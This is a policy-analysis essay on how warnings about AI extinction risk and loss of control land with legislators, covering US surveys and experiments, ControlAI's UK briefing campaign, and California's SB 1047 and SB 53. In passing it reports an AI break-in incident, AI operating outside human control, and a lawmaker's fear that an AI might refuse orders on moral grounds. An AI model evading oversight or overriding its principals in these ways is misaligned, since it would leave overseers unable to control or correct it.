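Legislators, unlike the people in these polls and trials, have a voting record to defend. They also hear many arguments second-hand, because aides read advocates' emails first and decide which ones the member should see. Congressional aides are 27 years old on average, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). A young aide who is afraid of embarrassing the member may therefore decide whether the member sees an extinction warning.

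In the survey behind that article, 57% of aides wanted a mix of federal and state rules for AI and 37% wanted federal rules alone, according to HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*, which also notes how closely the two parties' aides agreed. But the question was who should regulate AI, so the answers can't show which danger would make an aide recommend a bill.

Legislators respond to information. The political scientist Adam Zelizer ran a field experiment that gave state legislators briefings on pending bills. The Niskanen Center reports that the briefings made them more likely to cosponsor those bills and also changed their office mates' behaviour. Christian Fong of the University of Michigan found that when members of Congress joined a new committee mid-term, the colleagues who usually cosponsored bills with them began to vote with them more often on that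 committee's subjects. An advocate who convinces one well-informed member may therefore also influence colleagues who would never have agreed to a meeting.

However, party politics can easily outweigh a briefing. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators take their priorities from national politicians as well as from constituents, and that politically engaged partisans in their states influence them most. If so, one hostile remark about AI safety from a president could undo the effect of many briefings.

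### Six emails to the state legislatures

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, ran the main experiment on how lawmakers respond to arguments about AI. In late 2021, they worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email the offices of all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random.

Each of the six emails combined one of three kinds of content with one of two themes. The content was a story, expert information with fact sheets, or, for the control group, only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The theme was either technological and economic competition or the ethical and social effects of AI. One story was about rivalry with China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The emails invited legislators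 to a webinar that December, and the researchers counted who clicked on the links, registered or attended.

*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff had thought that legislators might rely especially on expertise for such a technical subject, and were surprised that stories did just as well. Ethical and social arguments also did as well as economic ones in both parties. This is encouraging for advocates who emphasize present harms, since a wrongful arrest apparently interested Republican offices as much as the race with China did.

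The percentages are relative increases, so they can sound larger than they are. If 5% of the roughly 2,430 offices in the control group had engaged, that would be about 120 offices, compared with 156 in the similarly sized group that received expert information and 163 in the one that received a story. The story and expert groups would then differ by seven offices, and either approach could be better by a percentage point without the experiment detecting it.

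Offices in well-resourced, full-time legislatures engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet legislated on AI. The experiment took place about a year before ChatGPT came out, when an email about AI was still a novelty. Many states have since passed AI laws and their legislators have heard a lot more about the subject, so the finding about states without AI laws may no longer help advocates much.

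The study also measured interest rather than support, and the person who clicked may have been an aide. None of the six emails mentioned extinction. An email with "AI could kill everyone" in the subject line might get more clicks than any of them, but some would come from people who wanted to show it to a colleague as a joke, so clicks on an extinction message would be an especially poor guide to votes.

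The finding that the stories worked is easier to apply. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* reports a similar finding from emails to federal and state policymakers about substance use. Advocates have no story like Robert Williams's to tell about extinction, but since the summer of 2026 they have been able to use the Hugging Face break-in as a story about loss of control.

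### What turns an AI bill into a party fight

In a divided legislature, a bill needs votes from both parties. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, examined how early state laws on AI kept or lost bipartisan support. They surveyed state legislators from December 2021 into early 2022 and traced four cases of Idaho, Illinois and Colorado regulating particular uses of AI between 2019 and 2022.

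In the survey, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, and 73% considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) differed little in this concern, but they disagreed about how to oversee AI. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, while 53% of Republicans preferred looser oversight.

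Only 129 offices in 44 states responded, about 2% of those invited. They included roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the survey could easily have missed a real gap of 15 points between the parties. The large disagreements it found are therefore more trustworthy than the agreements.

Jacobson and colleagues identify four potential triggers of partisanship: how sponsors define the problem, which policy tools they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the bill falls into. Their survey had no question about extinction, but the triggers suggest where an extinction frame would avoid partisan division and where it might cause it.

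| Trigger | When the parties mostly agreed | When they divided | Probable effect of an extinction frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Transparency (Idaho, 2019) | Racial bias (Illinois and Colorado, 2021) | Agreement, since neither party owns the issue |
| Policy tool | Notice and consent (Illinois, 2019) | Reports to the state on applicants' race (Illinois, 2021) | Division, if it leads to licensing or a ban |
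| Participants | Academics (Colorado, 2022) | Insurers against civil rights groups (Colorado, 2021) | Depends on who gives the warning |
| Policy area | Government's own use of technology (Idaho, 2019) | Insurance and consumer protection (Colorado, 2021) | Depends on which committee or agency takes charge |

A 2019 Idaho bill shows how much the definition of a problem can matter. It concerned software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents denied there was a problem. The sponsor, a Republican, then stressed that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. Legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free from bias, kept the public's right to inspect it, and passed the bill unanimously.

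Complaints about algorithmic bias were already part of an old argument about race, unlike complaints that algorithms are a "black box." Warnings of extinction should be more like the black-box complaint, because a Republican who hears about biased algorithms knows which party usually raises that issue, but has no such cue when hearing about AI escaping human control. An extinction frame therefore seems less likely than some present-harms frames to provoke a partisan reaction.

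In the Idaho debate, a lawyer who represented the state's criminal defence attorneys dismissed algorithmic bias as "a theoretical potential problem" and said that the unfairness of the existing bail system was real. If opponents could call bias theoretical when the software was already in use, they will say the same about extinction.

An extinction frame seems most likely to divide the parties over the choice of policy tool. In 2019, Illinois passed a law, with support from both parties, that required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race to the state, even though it included no means of enforcement. If Republicans will resist a reporting requirement, many will resist the Hawley and Blumenthal bill's proposal for an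 agency that has to approve each new model. In the survey, Republicans were about 31 percentage points less supportive than Democrats of giving government more AI capacity and expertise.

An advocate could avoid this by warning of extinction but asking only for risk assessments, which 45% of legislators supported, with no clear difference between the parties. But that approach is open to Soares's objection that nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for so little. A mild remedy is harder to explain the larger the danger an advocate describes, but strong remedies split the parties.

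Support for a bill also depends on who speaks for it. In 2021, ten insurance associations opposed Colorado's bill on the use of AI in insurance, twelve civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics testified. It passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics backed a bill to restrict facial recognition, and few of the technology's users sided with its developers. Some Republicans voted for that bill. Scientists who warn of extinction might likewise reassure both parties. But a testing bill would also face opposition from AI developers, whose lobbying has become better coordinated since then.

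Sponsors can sometimes choose the policy area in which legislators will discuss a bill, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which widened the debate beyond policing. Hawley and Blumenthal link frontier AI to national security by giving testing to the Department of Energy, which also looks after America's nuclear weapons. That may help with Republicans, but it could also bring in a dispute over autonomous weapons, since 65% of Democrats in the survey thought the risks of such weapons outweighed the benefits, compared with 29% of Republicans.

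None of the four triggers operated alone in these cases. The Illinois amendment introduced both a tougher tool and the subject of race, and either could have lost it Republican votes. The researchers also studied only measures that became law, so they left out any bill that failed because of partisanship.

Jacobson and colleagues think the period of easy cooperation is ending. They cite Vice President JD Vance, who told the 2025 Paris summit on AI, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI Safety". Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, find that Democratic-leaning states now lead on AI legislation. If voters and legislators come to associate "AI safety" with Democrats, they will see extinction warnings as Democratic too, even though the danger is not partisan.

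### What members of Congress say in public

An analysis of public statements by members of Congress suggests that this had only partly happened. Its author had one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, search the web for everything each member had said about AI. A second model, GPT-4o, used the results to score how seriously each member took artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas), how much they worried about existential risk, and how far they saw AI as a contest with China. The author instructed GPT-4o to base the existential risk score on concern about humanity as a whole and not just the United States. The author then plotted the scores against a rating of how liberal or conservative each member was.

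Few members took AGI seriously, and whether they did had no obvious connection to ideology. Concern about existential risk was also unrelated to party for most members, but most of those with the highest scores were Democrats. The most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to talk about AI only in terms of China.

The author lists 21 members of Congress who take AGI seriously: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats. The list shows a sharper partisan divide than the plots do. By the author's labels, ten of the eleven on the Democratic side worry at least somewhat about safety, compared with at most four of the ten Republicans. The other six Republicans mainly want to beat China.

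The numbers are tiny and the categories are loosely defined, but the results suggest a danger for advocates. Persuading a legislator that AI will soon match human beings is only part of the argument for a testing bill. A legislator who believes this and distrusts China may conclude that America has to get there first, and become less willing to accept anything that slows American companies down.

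The method has weaknesses. The search found no substantial statements from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and a language model's score for "concern" can change with the wording of its instructions. The author checked quotations against their sources, found very few errors, and spot-checked the scores. Members also don't always say in public what they think, as Soares's stories of private praise suggest. The members who speak most clearly about the danger have unusual technical backgrounds. Bill Foster is a physicist, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer has been studying for a master's in machine learning.

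Judging by the models used, the analysis seems to predate the incidents of summer 2026. Some members of both parties were already uneasy that spring. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a House subcommittee's roundtable in April at which the discussion turned existential, though many of the worries were narrower. One Democrat was alarmed that federal workers might be giving chatbots sensitive data, and one Republican feared that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let soldiers kill. By September, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026), both parties were floating proposals amid concern that developers could lose control of their models. The incidents may have moved lawmakers in a way that years of warnings had not, although an approaching election gives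 politicians other reasons to float proposals.

Calls for a ban can hardly put bargaining pressure on policymakers who doubt that Congress will pass any AI law. In an older poll for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass*, taken before Congress renewed the law that funds the Federal Aviation Administration, 13% of respondents on Capitol Hill thought AI regulation was likely to pass that year.

### Local officials and security professionals

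Local politicians were worried about AI before most of the current campaigns began. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in April and May 2022, and 504 in May and June 2023. Most expected AI to create significant risks for society over the coming decades. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the CAIS letter on extinction appeared during the second, so a change in officials' views between the two years can't show whether extinction warnings caused it. The results are now mainly useful as a record of what officials thought at the time.

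*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more recent survey of 111 national security practitioners and experts, who advise on security and sometimes make the decisions. The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% work or have worked for the US government, including in the Pentagon, the State Department, the intelligence agencies and Congress.

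| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, among the top three threats? | 72% said yes |
| Is humans gradually ceding agency to AI among the top three? | 39% said yes |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median answer 33% |
| How likely is an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents said at least 10% |
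| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | Most said less than 1% |

The third and fifth answers can be consistent, because respondents seem to imagine that people could lose control of an AI system and survive. The Hugging Face break-in, which became public days after the survey closed, would arguably count as AI operating outside human control. An advocate could therefore talk to these officials about loss of control without asking them to accept that it ends in extinction.

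The ranking of threats favours the bioweapons frame, though the option that 72% chose also covered cyber weapons. At the survey's launch, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said that 70% of respondents thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons and that 33% thought it would within two or three years. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes both figures. They add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of people who each chose one answer. The level of agreement surprised Hopkins, who had found less among people who build biological AI models or have worked in laboratories. Legislators who ask biologists about the bioweapons argument may therefore get a more sceptical answer than those who ask generals.

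About three-quarters of respondents rated testing and evaluation as an effective way to reduce catastrophic risk, even though most put the chance of extinction below 1%. Many also complained that the government cannot check what AI vendors tell it. The advocate can therefore argue for the testing bill without appealing to catastrophe, because an official who has to buy these systems wants to know whether they work.

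Respondents were much less enthusiastic about slowing down. When asked to weigh the speed of development against safety, 38% chose a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. People with these views would be more likely to support a bill on testing than a ban.

The most quoted result is that 61% rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. That figure covers only the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, so it represents about 34 people, or fewer than a third of the whole sample. Tkeshelashvili also overstated the findings at the launch by saying that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Their median estimate was 33%, so at least half of them put the chance at 33% or lower.

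The sample probably leans towards people who are concerned about AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that ran the survey, recruited people through its professional networks, and 85% of them worked on AI's risks and opportunities. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, paid for the project. The survey may reflect the views of the officials an advocate is most likely to meet, but we shouldn't expect an ordinary member of Congress to share them.

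### The trial that nobody has run

No later randomised test of AI risk messages on officials or their staff appears to have been published. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) has a design that would suit such a test, but its participants were AI experts. It randomly assigned them to read one of four texts: a summary of the danger by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning by Bill Joy about several technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that mentioned no existential risk. Researchers could do the same with legislative aides and then ask them for a recommendation on an AI testing bill.

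Repeating the email experiment with messages about extinction, bioweapons and present harms, plus a control, would be cheap but would probably miss small effects. There are only about 7,300 state legislators, so each of the four versions would go to about 1,825 offices. If 5% responded to the control email, another version would have to raise that to about 7% for researchers to have a good chance of detecting the difference, a bigger relative gain than stories achieved in 2021. Zelizer's approach may be more promising. Researchers could give randomly chosen legislators a briefing that opened with one danger or another, then count who cosponsored the bill.

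## A British campaign that briefs lawmakers on extinction risk

In late 2024, ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, began briefing members of the UK Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Its staff have met more than a hundred of these lawmakers in person to explain why experts think AI could wipe out humanity and to ask them to support a public statement. The campaign shows what politicians will sign after hearing the extinction argument, and what some of them did next. But it had no control group, and no researcher has randomly assigned legislators to hear about extinction, so we can't tell how a milder message would have done.

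### Inside the briefings

ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. Its adviser Leticia García Martínez wrote to lawmakers, kept writing when they didn't answer, and asked those who did to introduce her to colleagues. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks.

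The campaign's figures come from ControlAI itself. García Martínez updated them in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, and lgonza and a co-author used later ones in an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum. The last row is from Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

| Date | Briefings | Lawmakers supporting the statement |
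|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 parliamentarians | About 1 in 3 of those briefed |
| February 2026 | 140 first meetings, 14 of them with staff only | Over 100 |
| 5 May 2026 | Over 160 meetings | 125 |
| 30 July 2026 | – | More than 125 |

By May 2026, about 48.5% of the politicians who went into a meeting as non-supporters had signed. At that rate, some 160 meetings would produce fewer than 80 signatures, so 40 or more people probably signed without a briefing. For them, the argument may have mattered less than the names already on the list. García Martínez says that the first ten supporters were the hardest to get, and that after 40 or 50, lawmakers began to recruit one another. Emails from constituents produced far fewer signatures. ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, which lgonza and the co-author credit with five to ten.

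García Martínez found that telling lawmakers "AI poses an extinction risk" worked badly, because they would ask how, and an adviser from an unknown group had little authority to answer. Quoting the 2023 CAIS letter and handing over the list of signatories worked better. Lawmakers would scan the list and remark on the famous names. García Martínez only then explained why those people were worried, using simple lines that a politician could repeat to a constituent, such as that AI is "grown, not built". Opinion polls and press cuttings helped to show that the public cared. Comparisons with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must first demonstrate safety, also helped.

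Some lawmakers objected that the heads of AI companies exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez replied that independent scientists and former employees gave the same warning, and that some of them made great personal sacrifices to do so. The conservatives in the American focus groups also distrusted the company heads, so the objection is probably common. Other lawmakers and staff found AI too unimpressive to fear. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Some were defeatist, pointing out that governments had failed even to get videos of suicides off the internet. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop anything too dangerous.

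Another interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Since then, García Martínez has brought up practical next steps earlier in conversations, which is consistent with research on fear appeals.

### What the lawmakers signed

When ControlAI first showed its statement to staffers and MPs, they predicted that "nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it". They were wrong, but the opening sentence, where the word appears, commits signatories to very little. It reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have said the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Someone who thinks all those people are mistaken could still sign it truthfully. Signatories of the 2023 letter, by contrast, made the claim themselves.

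The rest of the statement praises specialised AI for boosting growth and public services, says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The governing Labour Party made that promise in 2024. Lawmakers therefore heard about extinction risk in the meeting, but the statement they signed argues for a moderate proposal on national security grounds.

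People who cite the signatures tend to stress the part that suits them. lgonza and the co-author describe a statement "recognising AI extinction risk", while ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* describes the signatories as recognising a national security threat. In January 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones told the House of Lords that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign, and that its proposals included a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence. The statement contains no such ban. The signatures do show that over a hundred politicians from several parties were willing to be publicly associated with the word "extinction". That is more than American members of Congress would do for Soares's book, though endorsing a book's whole argument is a bigger step.

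Signing also carried a fairly low political risk. Of the 125 supporters in May 2026, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and could not vote on a bill at Westminster. About half of the other 93 were members of the House of Lords, who never face re-election. The remaining 46 or so were MPs, out of 650 in the Commons. A Labour MP who signed was in effect asking the party to carry out its own policy.

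### Two debates in the House of Lords

The campaign's influence is easiest to trace in two short debates in January 2026, because peers thanked ControlAI for its help in both. According to Hansard (2026), Parliament's official record, Lord Fairfax opened the first on 8 January with a warning from the head of MI5 about AI systems that might evade human control. Fairfax asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international prohibition. Several peers repeated the warning of extinction, and nobody ridiculed it. The lack of ridicule is mildly reassuring for advocates, although García Martínez notes that parliamentarians rarely tell people to their face that an idea is stupid.

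Discussing extinction did not stop lawmakers from raising more immediate harms. Baroness Foster talked about AI toys and chatbots that had harmed children, and Baroness Kidron talked about the state's dependence on American technology companies.

The debate on 29 January is more relevant to radical flanks because it was about a radical demand, an international moratorium on superintelligence. Some speakers supported it, but others rejected it and asked for something milder in the same speech. According to Hansard, Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president, and wanted companies to report what they were doing and undergo audits. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium unenforceable. He asked the government to consult on giving the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests frontier models, a basis in law and the power to make companies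 submit to tests. Lord Patel said moratoriums would not work and preferred "measured regulation".

This looks like the compromise effect, with audits and compulsory tests as the middle option. But Tarassenko and Neville-Jones may have wanted those measures for years, in which case the moratorium only gave them an occasion to say so. That would be agenda-setting, which is still useful to moderates. Either way, the government did not change its position. Its minister, Baroness Lloyd, said existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use and declined to speculate about legislation.

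### From emergency powers to a ban

In March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, drafted with ControlAI's input. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such an emergency, including superintelligence. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored the amendment. Most AI development could continue under it, so it is closer to a moderate proposal than a radical one. By early May, the House of Commons had not considered it.

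On 8 September, Sobel then went much further and introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence outright. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill would restrict precursor technologies, create criminal penalties that include prison, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Sobel argued for it on grounds of security and sovereignty. The bill defines superintelligence by its capacity to damage the security of the United Kingdom, and Sobel told MPs, "we need to take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. ControlAI opens its private meetings with extinction, but Sobel, its main ally in the Commons, seems to have judged that MPs would respond better to other arguments.

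Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Stan mentions nobody from the devolved legislatures, so the fair comparison is with the 93 Westminster supporters of the milder statement. The ban attracted about three-quarters as many supporters in much less time. The two lists may contain different people, but the gap is smaller than one might expect, given that the statement asks the government to keep a manifesto promise and the bill would imprison people for building an AI system.

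ControlAI first asked lawmakers for binding regulation, and less than two years later it was asking them for a ban. It has been open about the change. García Martínez writes that as parliamentarians understood the issue better, the conversation could move on to prohibition. A legislator who worries about slippery slopes could use this history as evidence, and an advocate for audits who approaches the same offices may have to explain why audits would not also lead to a ban.

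The government refused to support the ban, but Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that it was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. Ministers had little reason to fear a bill that could hardly pass without their support, so bargaining pressure probably doesn't explain their interest in these measures. They may have wanted to offer a reasonable-sounding alternative, or may have been considering the measures anyway.

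### Burnham's call for human control

On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which it might improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham calls on all nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs it in 2027. The compact's four parts are human control, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and the use of AI for good purposes. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

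These are moderate proposals justified by a fear of losing control. Burnham did not ask for a ban and said the aim was not "to create a sense that all is doom". Asked about a British AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government has no timetable for a bill.

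ControlAI may have influenced this. In July, Sobel wrote that AI safety must be part of Britain's G20 presidency, and the letter of 11 September asked Burnham to use the presidency to seek an international agreement. Later that month, Burnham told the United Nations that Britain would use it to pursue common standards for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The timing is consistent with ControlAI's influence, but the G20 was an obvious place for a prime minister to raise the subject.

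Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave other reasons. In a transcript published by the Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham credits conversations with AI companies and other leaders, and a letter that had arrived from the AI Security Institute the day before. The institute's directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Byrne pointed out that a parliamentary report had set out similar principles two weeks earlier.

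Burnham was also dealing with a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions' computer systems, apparently carried out with the help of AI. Organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May 2026, but under Burnham's predecessor. If the campaign affected the speech, it probably did so indirectly, by making loss of control a respectable subject in Parliament before officials and company heads raised it with Burnham.

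### Whether milder legislation moved faster

Audits and testing rules did not advance alongside the ban, and the ban did not block any that were on their way to becoming law. Its failure would matter less to moderates if such measures had advanced, and more if the ban had blocked them.

| Proposal | Progress |
|---|---|
| Labour's promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI (2024) | No timetable for an AI bill by December 2026 |
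| Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, from a backbench peer (March 2025) | Introduced, then stalled |
| Emergency powers to shut down AI systems (March 2026) | Not considered by early May |
| Ban on superintelligence (September 2026) | Government refused support |
| Comprehensive AI law, requested by a human rights committee (September 2026) | Government pointed to existing regulators |

The backbench bill on AI regulation had its first reading in the Lords on 4 March 2025, and the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no later stage. ControlAI then had a few dozen supporters at most, and its ban would not be introduced for another eighteen months. In a Lords debate in June 2026, Lord Holmes was still asking for a cross-sector AI bill, and in July a minister answered a question about AI legislation by promising a bill on "regulation for growth",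 according to Hansard. The government was therefore reluctant to regulate AI before the ban was introduced, and it remains so. A desire for investment explains this reluctance better than a backlash against talk of extinction does.

Advocates who concentrate on present harms have not done better. The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (November 2026) criticized the government's "continued failure" to deliver AI regulation based on human rights, and cited a parliamentary committee's finding that AI systems make discrimination worse. These advocates could fairly add that a Cabinet committee now covers loss of control, while the government has left discrimination to existing regulators. But the government gave the human rights committee's request for a law much the same answer as it gave everyone else's, so this difference is at most a sign of unequal attention.

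The bill that is advancing, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, brings data centres under security rules and requires companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham conceded that it does not fully deal with AI. Government support matters more to its progress than its focus on familiar dangers, because it is the only measure here that the government wrote and wants to pass, and ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable.

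### How much credit the campaign deserves

lgonza and a co-author wrote the most detailed outside evaluation of the campaign, but it isn't independent. They disclose that they both belong to the Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and that they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and conclude that it recruited lawmakers at or near the fastest rate, with only about three staff working on Parliament.

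That conclusion depends on how one counts. According to the evaluation, 125 people signed in sixteen months, or about eight a month. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in a year, or about seven a month. But ControlAI's total includes peers and devolved politicians, and it recruited about three MPs a month. García Martínez also dates the first briefings to September 2024, three months before the evaluation's start date. However, the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and a cause that most of the public already supported, whereas hardly any politician had heard of superintelligence.

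More importantly, the evaluation measures how quickly people signed. Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law, which began in 2005, had a government bill within 18 months, while ControlAI had none after two years. None of the comparison campaigns framed AI policy differently, so the evaluation can't show whether the word "extinction" attracted lawmakers or put some off. A statement about security alone might have had 250 signatures.

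The conversion rate has a similar problem, because a politician who spends 45 minutes hearing about AI risk is already more interested than one who ignores the email, and ControlAI has not published how many ignored it. The rise from one in three to almost one in two may reflect a better pitch, the growing list of colleagues who had signed, or the news. García Martínez mentions the scandal over sexualised deepfakes as one outside cause. ControlAI had 125 signatures before the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in can't explain those, but it may well explain why a ban that had seemed far-fetched gained 70 supporters that September.

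ControlAI's best reply is that its critics' prediction failed. Experienced staffers said the word "extinction" would drive lawmakers away, but lawmakers from across the political spectrum signed anyway. García Martínez expected meetings to differ greatly by party, but found that a politician's background mattered more. The campaign also faced much larger opponents. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry in about the same period, compared with roughly one for ControlAI, so the lack of a law may be due more to access to ministers than to the message. Finally, the milder bill had stalled by itself, so there was little progress for extinction warnings to undo.

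This is strong evidence that such warnings don't make an advocate unwelcome, at least in Britain, where AI has not yet become a party issue. It is weaker evidence that the warnings were necessary. The AI Security Institute's directors seem to have influenced Burnham more with one cautious letter about oversight than ControlAI influenced the previous government in a year and a half, though the directors had the advantage of working for the government they were warning.

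## State laws on frontier AI and the campaigns against them

Some American states, unlike Britain, have passed laws on frontier AI, so they offer evidence of what kind of bill gets through. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on frontier AI in September 2024 and signed a milder one exactly a year later. New York and Illinois have since adopted laws of their own. The two California bills make an unusually good comparison because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both, and Newsom decided whether to sign both.

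### Two bills from one senator

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a company would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. The bill would also have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. If a violation hurt someone or created an imminent threat, the state's attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence.

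SB 53, the 2025 bill, replaced most of this with disclosure requirements. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model. In its analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls this a "very light-touch approach" and notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. A company could therefore comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

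| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | No prohibition, but risk assessments must be disclosed |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or, for cyberattacks and crimes by AI, $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
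| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | The same |
| Loss of control | Crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight | Crimes by a model with no meaningful oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30% | $1 million |

Neither SB 1047's definition of harm nor SB 53's mentions extinction, though both would cover an AI that killed everyone. SB 53, the milder bill, is more explicit about loss of control because it lists evading human control among the routes to catastrophe. SB 1047 did not, though it treated the escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as an incident to report.

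### Who brought up extinction

Wiener presented SB 1047 as a set of reasonable precautions rather than as a bill to prevent extinction. In his statement to the Assembly's privacy committee, he promised "responsible, appropriate guardrails" and recalled the harm done by letting earlier technologies grow unchecked. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes him making the same argument: "Let's just get out ahead of it." The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* focused on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and crimes committed by AI systems. Only a year after CAIS organised the 2023 letter on extinction, its political arm, which co-sponsored the bill, wrote to the committee about public safety, national security and "sensible guardrails".

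*SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opens with a letter from current and former AI company employees who feared "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". Any legislator who read the first page would have seen the bill linked to extinction. The analysis repeats the employees' words to explain the bill's purpose, and also quotes the CAIS letter and the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause.

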